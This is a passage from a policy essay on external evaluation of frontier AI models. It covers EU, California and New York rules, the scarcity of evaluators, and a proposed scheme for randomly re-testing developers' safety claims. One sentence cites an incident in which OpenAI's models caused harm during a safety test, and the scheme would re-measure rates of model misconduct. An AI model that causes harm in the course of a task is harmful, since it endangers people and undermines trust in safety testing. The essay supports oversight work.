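The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the strictest requirement for outside testing of the rules discussed here. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harms. They must give the evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, and can't store or analyse the test data without permission. A company can skip the assessment only if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

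Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that many developers had signed, while Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The code is more specific than the White House accord about what evaluators should receive. But the company still finds its own evaluator, and the exception for failed searches could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

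California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and say how much they used third-party evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A sincere but overoptimistic self-evaluation could therefore be legal, and such optimism is one likely cause of the banks' rating gaps.

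New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports rather than compulsory outside audits. Neither state law, as passed, would produce the paired results needed to calculate a gap.

### Secrecy, staff and speed

Developers have good reasons to limit access, because a stolen model could be dangerous and training methods are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that company auditors and prospective buyers already handle secrets under strict contracts, often in isolated digital or physical workspaces. OpenAI's embedded evaluators also work on its premises and devices. Another option is a secure computing environment that keeps each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

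Secure workspaces protect information from theft, but they don't help a reader who receives a heavily redacted report. Publishing only the developer's and evaluator's figures for the same claim would reveal much less than publishing the evidence behind a whole risk assessment, so secrecy is a weaker objection to re-testing individual results than to broad audits.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues think that many companies could get an AAL-1 audit if evaluators hired specialists from fields such as computer security, but there aren't enough people for the higher levels. Their support for expanding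 audits deserves some caution, because several of them work for organisations that would do the audits. Still, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, also describes suitable experts as scarce.

Fast releases make the shortage worse. Evaluators who get only a few days can't run many tests, and developers don't want to delay a launch to let them finish. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that testing should start during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since OpenAI's models caused harm during a safety test. But earlier testing can't replace later checks, because a model may change before its release. Evaluators can also re-test some claims after the release, as the banks do with finished projects. That would be too late to stop a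 bad release, but it would show how much to trust the developer next time.

The objection that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill has the weakest reply so far. Standard contracts would stop a developer from offering worse terms to a critical evaluator, but they wouldn't require the developer to invite that evaluator back. A law could, or an agreement that gave someone else the power to assign evaluators.

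### A small re-testing scheme

A limited version of the Gujarat design looks feasible for claims that two teams can measure separately. Six large developers could each keep a public list of such claims from their system cards, including scores for dangerous abilities, safeguard failure rates and rates of misconduct in tests. Once a year, a body that neither developers nor evaluators controlled would draw ten claims at random from each list. It would then assign an evaluator at random from a qualified pool, excluding any with a conflict of interest. The evaluator would receive a fixed fee, funded by a levy on the developers.

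The evaluator would repeat the developer's test with the same set-up for seven of the ten claims, and test the other three by its own method. Keeping the two groups separate would show whether a difference came from the developer's measurements or from its choice of test. A second evaluator would repeat a few of the first one's tests, and part of the fee could depend on how closely their results matched.

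If ten re-tests took about as much work as an AAL-1 audit, the scheme would cost roughly $1.8–3.6 million a year, plus the second checks and administration. It would need about six small teams for a few weeks or months, which seems possible even with today's shortage.

Sixty re-tests would be enough for a rough overall estimate. If one claim in five were seriously wrong, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. For a single developer with ten claims, the margin would be about 25 points, too wide for a ranking, and would fall to about 14 after three years. But even one year's sample would make exaggeration risky. Ten re-tests would find at least one seriously wrong claim 65% of the time if one in ten of a developer's claims were seriously wrong, and 89% of the time if one in five were. This assumes that the evaluator recognises a wrong claim when it tests one, which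 is hard when failure rates are low. To distinguish a 1% safeguard failure rate from a 2% rate reliably, the developer and the evaluator would each need to try about 2,300 requests. Software can send that many quickly, but somebody would have to check that it scored the answers correctly.

The assigning body would publish all the results on a fixed date, with the developer's comments beside them. It would compare the developer's own figures with the independent ones, giving the difference in points for test scores and the ratio for failure rates, and mark which results favoured the developer. Developers could correct factual errors and report fixes, but the original comparison would stay on the record. Publishing both figures would reveal little about how a model works, and evaluators could withhold the details of dangerous tests.

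Developers replace and withdraw models within months, whereas roads stay in place. The scheme would therefore work only if each developer kept the exact version it had tested, along with its safeguards and test software, until the re-tests were finished. The scheme would also leave out overall judgements such as "low risk", which nobody can measure twice in this way.

A developer could still refuse to provide a model or say that it had lost the test software. Financial auditors qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a client withholds important evidence. The assigning body could similarly list the claim as unverified, give the reason, and count it separately from the claims that evaluators had re-tested. Dropping the claim from the sample would let developers improve their record by withholding whatever they expected to fail.
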